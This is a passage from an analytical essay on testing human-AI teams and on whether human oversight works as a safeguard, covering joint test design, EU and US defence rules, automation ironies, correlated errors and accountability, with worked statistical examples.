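A joint test needs results for people alone, for the system alone and for both together, on comparable cases. The office could divide its old applications at random into two sets. Half the screeners would handle the first set alone and then the second with the system, and the other half would use the system for the first set and then handle the second alone. If everyone worked alone first, the office might mistake improvement from practice for a benefit of the system. The system would also mark every file without a screener, and the office would keep those marks to calculate m and o.

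All this assumes that each file has a right answer. For work that doesn't, such as writing a report, Yi and colleagues had experts break each job into 5 to 20 criteria, then applied the same criteria whether an AI system produced the work alone or with a person. They recruited only freelancers with perfect satisfaction scores to write the criteria and grade the work. That makes sense for graders, but the operators in a joint test should be ordinary users, not a "golden" crew.

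The test should also resemble the real job. ARLIS suggests field exercises, war games, and passively collecting data while people use a fielded system, which does not disturb them. A grants office testing its screener would keep the phone calls and the five o'clock deadline. It would also include a day like the one with 120 referrals, because testing only on quiet days would overstate how much the screener helps.

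Part of the testing time should be free play, in which operators do the job however they like while testers watch. The Department of Defense recommends free play for finding emergent behaviour and tells testers to follow up on whatever they find. A scripted test would not show that a screener sorts her queue by the system's marks, because the script would set the order in which she opens files.

Operators also need time to learn. Suppose screeners working alone get 80 of 1,000 applications wrong. With the system, they get 90 wrong in the first week, while they are learning when to trust it, and 67 wrong in the sixth. An office that tested for only one week would reject a system that would have helped. It could also accept one that doesn't help, if screeners check carefully at first and then grow complacent. The department advises also evaluating the system and its users after release, and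 updating the users' training as the system's behaviour changes.

Finally, the office has to choose which arrangement to test. If screeners approve every mark during the test and the manager later lets letters go out unless someone objects, the test result no longer applies. The method is already expensive, and testing every arrangement would multiply the cost, so most offices could compare only two or three.

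### The objection that the measures are immature

Critics can cite the Department of Defense's own guidebook on autonomous systems, in which the department acknowledges that its models and measures for teams of people and machines are not yet comprehensive or mature. Several of the 13 concepts still need new survey scales, and there are no ready-made measures for explanations and emergent behaviour. A test built on poor measures could give a result that looks precise but means little.

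The objection applies to some of a joint test's measurements more than others. Counting wrong final answers requires no theory of trust, so an office with weak measures of trust or awareness can still learn whether its screeners do better with the system, though it may not learn why.

Explanations are also fairly easy to test, even without a standard measure. The office could show the system's reasons to half its screeners, chosen at random, and only the marks to the others, then compare m and o. If the reasons are persuasive whether or not the mark is correct, o will fall and m will rise. This would measure how the explanations affected the screeners' decisions, but not whether the explanations accurately described how the model worked.

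The objection is more serious for emergent behaviour, because testers cannot list in advance what they are looking for. They can at least calculate how little an uneventful test proves. If a behaviour occurs at a constant rate of λ times an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. After 300 hours of free play without an incident, testers can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above one per 100 hours. Fifty screeners in an office work 400 hours in one eight-hour day, which is longer than the whole test. The calculation also assumes that testers would recognise the behaviour if they saw it.

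*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that the difficulties of testing people and AI systems together are real but surmountable, and that the need for AI that works with people outweighs them. This argument supports doing the research, but it offers no reassurance to an office that has to decide this year.

If enlarging the map can change which arrangement works best, as the minefield simulation suggests, a joint test in a small town may not predict results in a city, even with better measures. No office can afford to test its screeners everywhere. Simulation could narrow the choice of conditions to test, but it needs rules for how people behave, and only tests with people can show whether those rules are right. Testers would have to alternate between the two methods. They would measure m and o with a modest group of screeners, put those values into the simulation, and use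 it to choose the conditions for the next group.

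## The case for human involvement as a safeguard

A joint test with the better grants system would count against the screener, because she raises the number of wrong answers from 20 to about 41 per 1,000. The office could still have a good reason to keep her. In an invented case, a faulty update once every two years makes the system reject nearly everyone who lives in a flat. Without a screener, 800 families would be wrongly rejected before their complaints reached anyone who could act. A screener who notices that applicants from flats keep being rejected stops the run after 50. She prevents 750 wrong answers, which is more than the 500 or so she adds in two years of ordinary work at 1,000 applications a month.

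If faulty updates came only once in four years, she would add about 1,000 wrong answers while preventing 750. A joint test lasting a few weeks would probably include no faulty update, so it would measure the errors her review adds but miss the ones it prevents. The office could also prevent most of the same errors, while adding fewer, by letting her halt a run but not change individual marks.

### What people can add

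People can use information that nobody gave the system. A screener may know that a local factory closed last week, so its workers' payslips no longer show what they earn. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that this kind of knowledge matters most in ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge which it is from the child's behaviour and the context, while a computer compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less clutter.

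Ramos's own experience counts against the accuracy of human judgement. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and had been in a firefight for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that an AI system that flagged contradictions between sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. He wants such systems to inform the decision and a person to make it. This division of work is reasonable, but he supports it with argument and experience and doesn't compare error rates.

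Another advantage is that people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the weaker grants system marks 100 of 1,000 files wrongly, and a screener working alone gets 80 wrong. A second opinion is more useful if the system and the screener get different files wrong.

| Outcome for 1,000 files | Errors unrelated | Errors overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system is wrong | 92 | 20 |
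| Only the screener is wrong | 72 | 0 |
| Both are wrong | 8 | 80 |

The screener and the system agree on a wrong answer in only 8 cases if their errors are unrelated, but in 80 if they both get the same badly scanned files wrong. To get the benefit, the screener has to reach her own answer before she sees the system's mark, or she will start to repeat its errors.

A disagreement shows only that one of them is wrong, but that may be enough for a safeguard. She can hold a letter back without knowing the right answer, provided that a short delay does little harm. If their errors are unrelated, however, the office would have to hold 164 of every 1,000 letters and find someone to settle the disagreements.

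People can also be held responsible for what they do. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. An employer can discipline a person, and a court can question one. The Pentagon has applied the same idea to software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance in effect since 8 September 2026 keeps development teams fully accountable for code they generate with AI. The guidance also requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions.

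Accountability does not always require an operator, though. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook on autonomous systems that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. An organisation can therefore hold people responsible without asking them to monitor the system. Critics add that an overseer may be blamed for a failure she had no real chance of stopping.

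### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen (European Commission, *Article 14*, official online edition, as it stood on 27 July 2026).

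A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
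- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

*Recital 73*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that, where appropriate, a system should have operational constraints it cannot override and should respond to its human operator.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Two checks catch more false matches when they are independent. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of false matches and their misses are unrelated, the pair will miss 1 percent. If the second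 reviewer relaxes because the first has approved the match, and misses half of what the first let through, the pair will miss 5 percent.

None of these duties is in force yet. Lawmakers postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. An independent online edition of *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Annex III includes decisions on who qualifies for essential public benefits, so it might cover a European grants office. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery.

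Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and no response time. A provider could train overseers to recognise automation bias and still not know how often they give in to it. The list is useful for designing a safeguard, but meeting every item on it does not show that the safeguard works.

### What US defence policy requires

US policy on autonomous weapons also does not fix how much human control is required. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every case. The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so a person need not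 approve each shot.

The directive requires that trained operators be able to readily understand the interface, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Before most autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify, among other things, that tests have shown that the interface and training allow appropriate human judgement. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

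Some operator-supervised weapons do not need the review. They include weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, in which many missiles may arrive at once, if they fire only at objects such as missiles or drones. Such weapons are supposed to let the operator intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but operators have the least time to intervene during saturation attacks.

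These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public as of early October 2026. When the memorandum came out, the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 directive as current.

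Military targeting policy could shift from human approval of actions to human monitoring. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military, in a revision approved in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the document, a human initiates actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The shift to monitoring would make the operator's speed far more important.

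### Designing the safeguard

The legal texts list the general abilities an overseer should have, but a designer has to work out what the overseer must do about a particular danger. In another invented example, driverless trucks carry insulation panels around a depot, staff cross the yard on a marked footpath, and a supervisor watches the trucks on screens.

The designers start with a specific hazard, in which a truck leaves its lane and drives across the footpath while someone is on it. "The truck malfunctions" would be too vague, because different malfunctions have different signs and may need different responses. For example, a truck heading for the footpath should stop, but a truck whose load has caught fire inside a warehouse should not.

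The designers then decide what the supervisor must notice and by when. Here, the sign is a front wheel crossing the painted edge of the lane, and the designers measure 8 seconds from that moment until the truck could hit someone. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, urges designers to find out early where an AI component is likely to fail and how time pressure will affect the people using it. If designers overestimate the component, people may suddenly have to take over without enough time or resources.

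The supervisor also needs information that doesn't depend on the part that has failed. If a truck has misjudged its position, its own map will show it safely in its lane, so she needs a camera on a pole. Several sources can also share one mistake, as Ramos found when his snipers, his machine-gun team and the radio intercepts all pointed to the same wrong conclusion. She also needs to know when the system has low confidence in its output. Cummings partly blames a pedestrian's death in a 2018 Uber self-driving trial on the designers' choice not to alert the safety driver when the car's vision system was having difficulty identifying a potential threat.

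The supervisor must also have the power to stop any truck without asking her manager, and without a reprimand if the truck turns out to have been fine. Her stop button should reach the brakes by a route that the AI software cannot block. The truck must also stop somewhere safe, not across an emergency exit. Some stops will be needless, so the depot should decide in advance how many it will tolerate. Otherwise the supervisor may learn from her manager's complaints to wait until she is certain, and lose the time she needs to act.

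Finally, the depot tests whether all this works. Testers plant known faults, called seeded errors, to see whether people catch them. They might shift a truck's estimate of its position by two metres, with a dummy on the footpath and a separate emergency brake ready. The supervisor should not know when the fault is coming, and testers should run some trials in the depot's busiest hour. They should set the pass mark beforehand and record both whether she stopped the truck and how quickly she responded.

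Cummings recommends repeating tests with people after release whenever the software or the environment changes meaningfully, though she acknowledges that researchers still have to define a "meaningful" software change. At the depot, even a new screen layout might qualify, since the supervisor could take a second longer to notice a fault.

### A time budget

The depot can add up the time each stage of the supervisor's response takes and compare the total with the 8 seconds available. She has a second to spare when she watches two trucks, but the safeguard fails when she watches six because she takes longer to look at the right screen.

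| Stage | Two trucks | Six trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the truck has left its lane | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Understanding what is wrong | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Acting, including the truck's braking | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total response | 7 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Time until harm | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time to spare | 1 second | −1 second |

Even in the first column, the safeguard is less reliable than it looks, because 7 seconds is only her average. If her response times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 second, she will take more than 8 seconds, and the safeguard will fail, about one time in six on a quiet day and about five times in six with six trucks.

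An alarm that cut her noticing time on a quiet day from 3 seconds to 1 would reduce her average response time to 5 seconds. On the same assumptions, she would then be late about once in 740 attempts. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since real response times often include a few very slow ones that a normal distribution leaves out. For example, a supervisor who has left her desk for a minute could take much longer than 8.5 seconds to respond.

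The depot could also give the supervisor more time. If trucks travelled at half speed near the footpath, harm would come after about 16 seconds, and a supervisor with six trucks would have 7 seconds to spare. Or each truck could wait for her permission before approaching the footpath. This would slow deliveries, but if she were distracted, the result would be a queue of trucks rather than an injury.

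### How older safety fields put a number on people

Safety engineers had to decide how far to rely on human operators long before current AI systems existed. In the chemical industry, many use layers-of-protection analysis, in which they estimate how often a dangerous fault will occur and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard will fail when needed.

Suppose a truck heads for an occupied footpath twice a year, the automatic brake fails one time in 100, and the supervisor fails one time in 10. The expected number of accidents is

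2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year

or one in 500 years. Without the supervisor, it would be 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. She reduces the risk by a factor of ten.

Analysts also commonly allow at most about a factor of ten for an operator's response to an alarm. They allow this only if the operator has a clear alarm, a practised procedure and enough time, which in a chemical plant usually means minutes. By that convention, the truck supervisor, with her 8 seconds, would probably get no credit.

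The response must also be independent of the other safeguards. If the automatic brake and the supervisor's alarm use the same sensor, a dead sensor can disable both. In the worst case, that sensor causes every brake failure, so she never gets an alarm when she needs one. The expected number of accidents then goes back to 0.02 a year, and she provides none of the apparent tenfold reduction.

Carmakers ask how many drivers could cope with a fault. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sorts hazardous events by how controllable they are.

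| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | At least 99 percent of drivers or other people involved can usually avoid harm |
| C2 | At least 90 percent can usually avoid harm |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 percent can usually avoid harm |

Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the driving situation arises to determine how rigorously they must develop the system. The scale runs from A to D, with D the strictest. For the most severe injuries in the most common situations, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. A carmaker that assumes its drivers will cope can therefore do less demanding engineering. Because this gives it a reason to be optimistic about them, the assumption needs evidence.

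### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the depot tests 20 supervisors with one seeded error each, and all 20 stop the truck in time. This result is some evidence that the safeguard works, but it isn't enough to show that it works nearly every time.

Let p be the true chance that a supervisor succeeds. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in n trials is pⁿ. To find the lowest success rate that the result can support with 95 percent confidence, the testers look for the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

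pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, this gives p = 0.861. If the true success rate were below about 86 percent, a perfect run of 20 would occur less than one time in 20. The depot can therefore claim a success rate of at least 86 percent, but up to 14 percent of real emergencies might still end in an accident.

To find how many trials a stronger claim needs, the testers take logarithms of both sides and solve for n:

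n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99, n is 298.07, which they must round up to 299.

| Success rate to show, at 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

If the safeguard fails once, the depot would need to extend the test to 473 trials, with no further failures, to show 99 percent. It would have to plan for this before starting, because testers who keep going until the results look good will pass some bad safeguards.

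Given these figures, the chemical industry's caution looks sensible. Crediting an operator with a factor of ten means claiming that she succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, and a depot could test that claim with 29 supervisors. Testing a factor of 100 would take 299 trials without a failure, which few organisations could run for each hazard.

The trials must also be independent. If 20 supervisors did 15 trials each, and results from the same supervisor had a correlation of 0.2, the figure used earlier for the screeners, the 300 trials would carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. Repeated trials also make supervisors more alert, because someone who has seen several seeded errors in one afternoon will be watching for the next. 299 successes with two trucks on the screen would not show how well a supervisor performs with six.

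### Which risks suit human control

Human involvement works best as a safeguard when the danger develops slowly, the person can see it, and someone can still undo the harm. The table applies these three conditions to several cases.

| Risk | Time to respond | Visible to the person? | Reversible? | Value of a human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong rejection letter, held until five o'clock | Hours | Yes, if the payslip is in the file | Yes, until someone posts it | High |
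| A faulty AI-written change to a safety function in software | As long as the review takes | Often not, if the bug is subtle | Yes, before the team installs it | Useful alongside automated tests |
| Small overpayments across thousands of households | Months | Not in any single file | Partly | Low without statistics on the whole group |
| A truck heading for the footpath | 8 seconds | Yes, with a separate camera | No | Weak, as a backup to an automatic brake |
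| A mistaken shot during a saturation attack | Seconds | Barely, among many targets | No | Low once the attack has begun |

Plenty of time is not enough to catch errors like the overpayments. A screener could spend an hour on each file and find nothing odd, because a payment that is £10 too high looks normal. An analyst who compared this month's average payment with last year's might find the problem in minutes. The analyst is also a human safeguard, but she needs average payments over time rather than individual files.

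Designers can sometimes change a risk so that a person can control it. Holding letters until the end of the day gives the screener time, and the half-speed limit does the same for the truck supervisor. A bank could delay large transfers for an hour so that a customer can cancel a fraudulent one. Each of these measures reduces the speed that made automation attractive.

Where no one can slow the danger down, people can still use their judgement beforehand, when they have time to think and ask questions. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to keep to limits of time and area that match its commander's intentions. A commander who knows that refugees will use a road at noon can set the weapon to stop operating there at eleven. The depot's supervisor could likewise keep the trucks parked on the day a school party visits.

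## The case against relying on human safeguards

Once the depot's trucks drive themselves, the supervisor spends nearly all her time watching trucks that are working properly. Sceptics doubt that someone in her position can step in well on the rare day when one malfunctions. Their classic text is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for emergencies.

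### The tasks that automation leaves

Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. The operator usually has to monitor the process and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may be a novice again, who makes the process swing back and forth around a new setting instead of moving it there smoothly. Operators also have to take over when the process is already going wrong and they have had no time to get a feel for it. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do that. Early automated plants could draw on people who had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

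Better automation gives human supervisors even less practice at handling emergencies. If a truck heads for the footpath twice a year and four supervisors share the shifts equally, each faces a real emergency about once every two years. If new software cuts the rate to once every five years, each faces one about every 20 years, and many will retire without seeing one.

Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

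Her broadest argument is that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions, which she called an impossible task. The argument is stronger for a system that predicts something nobody can check yet, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, than for the grants office, where a screener with enough time can work out the right answer from the file.

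### Losing track of the system

People who only watch a system can lose track of what it is doing and lose the skill to replace it, so they perform badly when they have to take over. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote about it in 1995. Endsley's later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), describes a conundrum in which, as an automated system becomes more reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take control.

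The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits this description. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells it from the French investigators' report and a journalist's account. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the plane switched to a mode in which the pilots had primary control and the computer no longer prevented a stall. One of the junior pilots raised the nose, although lowering it is the remedy for a stall.

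The plane's design then made recovery harder. When the nose was very high, the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning restarted, so the right action set off an alarm. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

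Those pilots had over 30 times as long to respond as the depot supervisor, who had 8 seconds, so having time does not guarantee a successful response. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, which suggests that lack of practice contributed. But a single crash cannot show how much of the failure came from lost skill and how much from confusing controls.

### Decisions too fast or too far away

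Machines may sometimes decide too quickly or too remotely for adequate human oversight, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation.

Distance alone can make a supervisor respond too late. Suppose the depot moves its supervisor to a regional control room, where the video reaches her two seconds late. When she supervises two trucks, her average response time rises from 7 seconds to 9, but the truck reaches the footpath after 8.

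Sparrow and colleagues also expect machines with the same design and training to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If the depot repaints its lanes and all six trucks misread the new paint, the supervisor could have six emergencies within a few seconds, and a safeguard that works for one runaway truck may then be useless.

### Why human and machine errors overlap

Multiplying a system's error rate by people's average miss rate works only if the two are unrelated.

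In an invented example, a new version of the grants system marks 5 percent of files wrongly. To find out how many errors its screeners miss, the office plants wrong marks in 100 randomly chosen files. The screeners miss 10 of the 100. The office multiplies 5 percent by 10 percent and expects 0.5 percent of files to still be wrong after screening.

But 200 of every 1,000 files are hard, with faint scans or complicated incomes. All of the system's own errors are in those files, and screeners miss far more errors there.

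| | Easy files | Hard files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Planted errors | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Planted errors missed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| System's own errors | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| System's own errors missed | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The screeners miss 40 percent of the errors in hard files, so 20 files in 1,000, or 2 percent, end with an uncorrected error. That is four times the rate the office expected. Neither rate includes correct marks that the screeners wrongly change. The test with planted errors accurately measured how well screeners catch random errors, but the system's errors aren't random.

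To put this generally, let the error rate e and the miss rate m vary from file to file. The share of files left with an uncorrected error is the average of e·m, and

average of e·m = (average of e) × (average of m) + covariance of e and m

The covariance measures how much e and m rise and fall together. Here the product of the averages is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and adding the covariance of 0.015 gives 0.02. The covariance would be negative if the system failed mainly on handwriting that people read easily, and the screeners would then catch more of its errors than the office expected.

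With a second reviewer, the office would underestimate uncorrected errors on the hard files by a factor of 16, up from 4 with one reviewer. It would expect 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10, or one uncorrected error in 2,000 files. The true figure for the hard files is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 16 in 2,000, even if the reviewers never influence each other.

The errors a system makes and the errors people miss are likely to overlap, because a faint scan, for example, is hard for both people and software. Repairs can increase the overlap, because developers often find and fix the obvious errors first. Suppose a system makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and a screener misses 5 percent of the obvious errors and 60 percent of the subtle ones. She misses 27 of the 100. After developers fix 50 of the obvious errors, she misses 24 or 25 of the remaining 50. Her miss rate has risen from 27 to 49 percent, although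 she is just as attentive as before.

### Rules that make a flawed system acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a weak human check, even if it catches some problems, does harm when officials treat it as a reason to adopt a system they would otherwise distrust.

Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but as worded, almost any human involvement avoids the restriction. Fourteen rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green concluded from earlier experiments that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for.

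One of Green's main examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Because the court worried about errors, bias and due process, it required warnings about the tool and said judges could use its scores to inform a sentence but not to determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green found this reasoning circular, because judges have no reason to consult scores that never change a sentence, and the court's worries remain if the scores do change sentences.

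His reading is a little harsh, since a score could be one of several considerations and change the outcome only in close cases. But the case supports his larger point. The court made human judgement a condition of using the tool, without evidence that judges could correct its mistakes. No one can know whether the court would otherwise have banned COMPAS, and the same doubt applies to any claim that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad systems.

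Some guidance tries to prevent rubber-stamping by treating a decision as fully automated if officials agree with the algorithm too often. This can increase errors when the system is accurate. Suppose the office with the better grants system, which gets 20 of 1,000 files wrong, tells its screener to change at least 50 marks. At most 20 of her changes can be corrections, so she has to change at least 30 correct marks to wrong ones. Even if she catches every error, the office ends up with at least 30 wrong marks, compared with 20 from the system alone.

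Green also argues that perfect oversight would not be enough. If a system violates people's rights when it works as intended, as he believes police facial recognition does, catching its errors only makes the system easier to defend. Test results cannot settle this objection because it is about what the government should be doing.

### Who takes the blame

Accountability is one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the person held accountable often had little control over what happened. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

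At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had overridden a working safety system, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

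Elish found the same pattern after the fatal crash in Uber's 2018 self-driving trial. Uber's system had disabled the Volvo test car's built-in automatic braking, yet the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. She may have been streaming video, and a distracted driver can deserve some blame, but Uber had given her the kind of job that Bainbridge thought people could not do.

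Green describes a similar case from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had said the technology was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The *New York Times* reported a "computer mistake". Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because they had no way to see the fault, and partly because the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry had assigned blame to the manufacturer. Her few famous cases can't establish how common moral crumple zones are, but they do show that a person can be named as responsible for harm they could not have prevented.

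### Can better design answer the sceptics?

Bainbridge thought that designers could fix some of the problems she described. She suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

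Another option is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes levels of automation between full manual and full automatic control as a way to keep operators involved. Green thinks it is promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

These measures help most against lost skill and inattention. They do less about overlapping errors, because a faint scan is hard to read even if the screener reads it before seeing the system's mark. To reduce the overlap, she needs information that the system didn't have, which she could get by phoning the applicant's employer whenever a file is hard to read. If that cut her miss rate on hard files from 40 to 10 percent, the office would get the 0.5 percent it first expected, but this would take 200 phone calls per 1,000 files.

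Bainbridge concluded that human operators cannot be relied on to handle failures that unfold within seconds. She wrote that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and that no one should build it if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Better screens or more training will not overcome the sceptics' objection in these cases.

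Training and redesign can also backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. In Bainbridge's own example, artificially raising the rate of computer failures might keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting the computer. The depot should therefore be careful how often it plants errors in ordinary work, outside tests.

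### Compared with nobody at all

Defenders of human safeguards can also reply that an imperfect check is better than none. In the example with hard files, the office was wrong about how much the screeners help, but they still reduce uncorrected errors from 50 to 20 per 1,000.

But if the screeners also change 3 percent of the correct marks to wrong ones, they add about 28 errors, and the office ends up with about 48 wrong answers, compared with 50 from the system alone. An office that believed the 10 percent miss rate would have expected about 33. The screeners then make almost no difference to everyday accuracy, and the argument for keeping them depends on rare events such as the faulty update.

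Accident reports are a poor guide to this comparison. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a flight that crashed and usually far fewer about one whose crew dealt with a fault and landed. Elish herself notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer. But those aircraft carry pilots, so their record supports automation with a crew, and we can't infer from it how safe they would be without one.

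Green opposes simply removing the person and letting an algorithm run by itself. If officials don't trust a system to work without frequent corrections, he wants them to improve it or stop using it.

### Evidence before reliance

Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm. If it planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would test how well people do so, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. It would publish its case for public review, adopt the system only after approval, and keep monitoring how officials used it. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test before adoption.

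He also matches the level of oversight to the decision, leaving more to people when the decision needs more discretion and when the algorithm is less trustworthy. Where fixed rules settle the answer and the algorithm has proved reliable, he would let the algorithm decide most cases, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. The grants office, with its written rules, comes close to this second case.

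Because the errors overlap, an agency that runs the test by planting errors in random files will get the reassuring 10 percent. It should instead collect files that the system got wrong, mix them with files the system got right, and give them to screeners who haven't seen them. With 50 genuine errors per 1,000 files, the agency could do this within a few weeks.

The depot can't, because its trucks head for the footpath only twice a year. It would have to stage emergencies, and even 299 perfect trials would support only a 99 percent success rate in the kinds of emergency it thought to stage. Under a strict version of Green's rule, the depot might then have to remove a supervisor who would have prevented an accident, only because it couldn't run enough trials to prove the supervisor effective.

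The depot could avoid this by keeping the supervisor but leaving her out of its safety calculation. With the automatic brake alone, it expects an accident once in 50 years. If its managers wouldn't run the trucks at that accident rate without her, her presence shouldn't change their decision. They would also have less excuse for blaming her after an accident. Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed system without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be allowed to pass the blame to those staff.

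## Whether a system's own score predicts results with people

Stand-alone scores can be used to decide which systems go on to more realistic testing only if systems that do well alone also tend to do well with people. A score that overstates how well people will do could still be useful if it showed which of two systems would help them more. Several recent trials allow a comparison between a system's own performance and what people achieved with it.

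### Members of the public seeking medical advice

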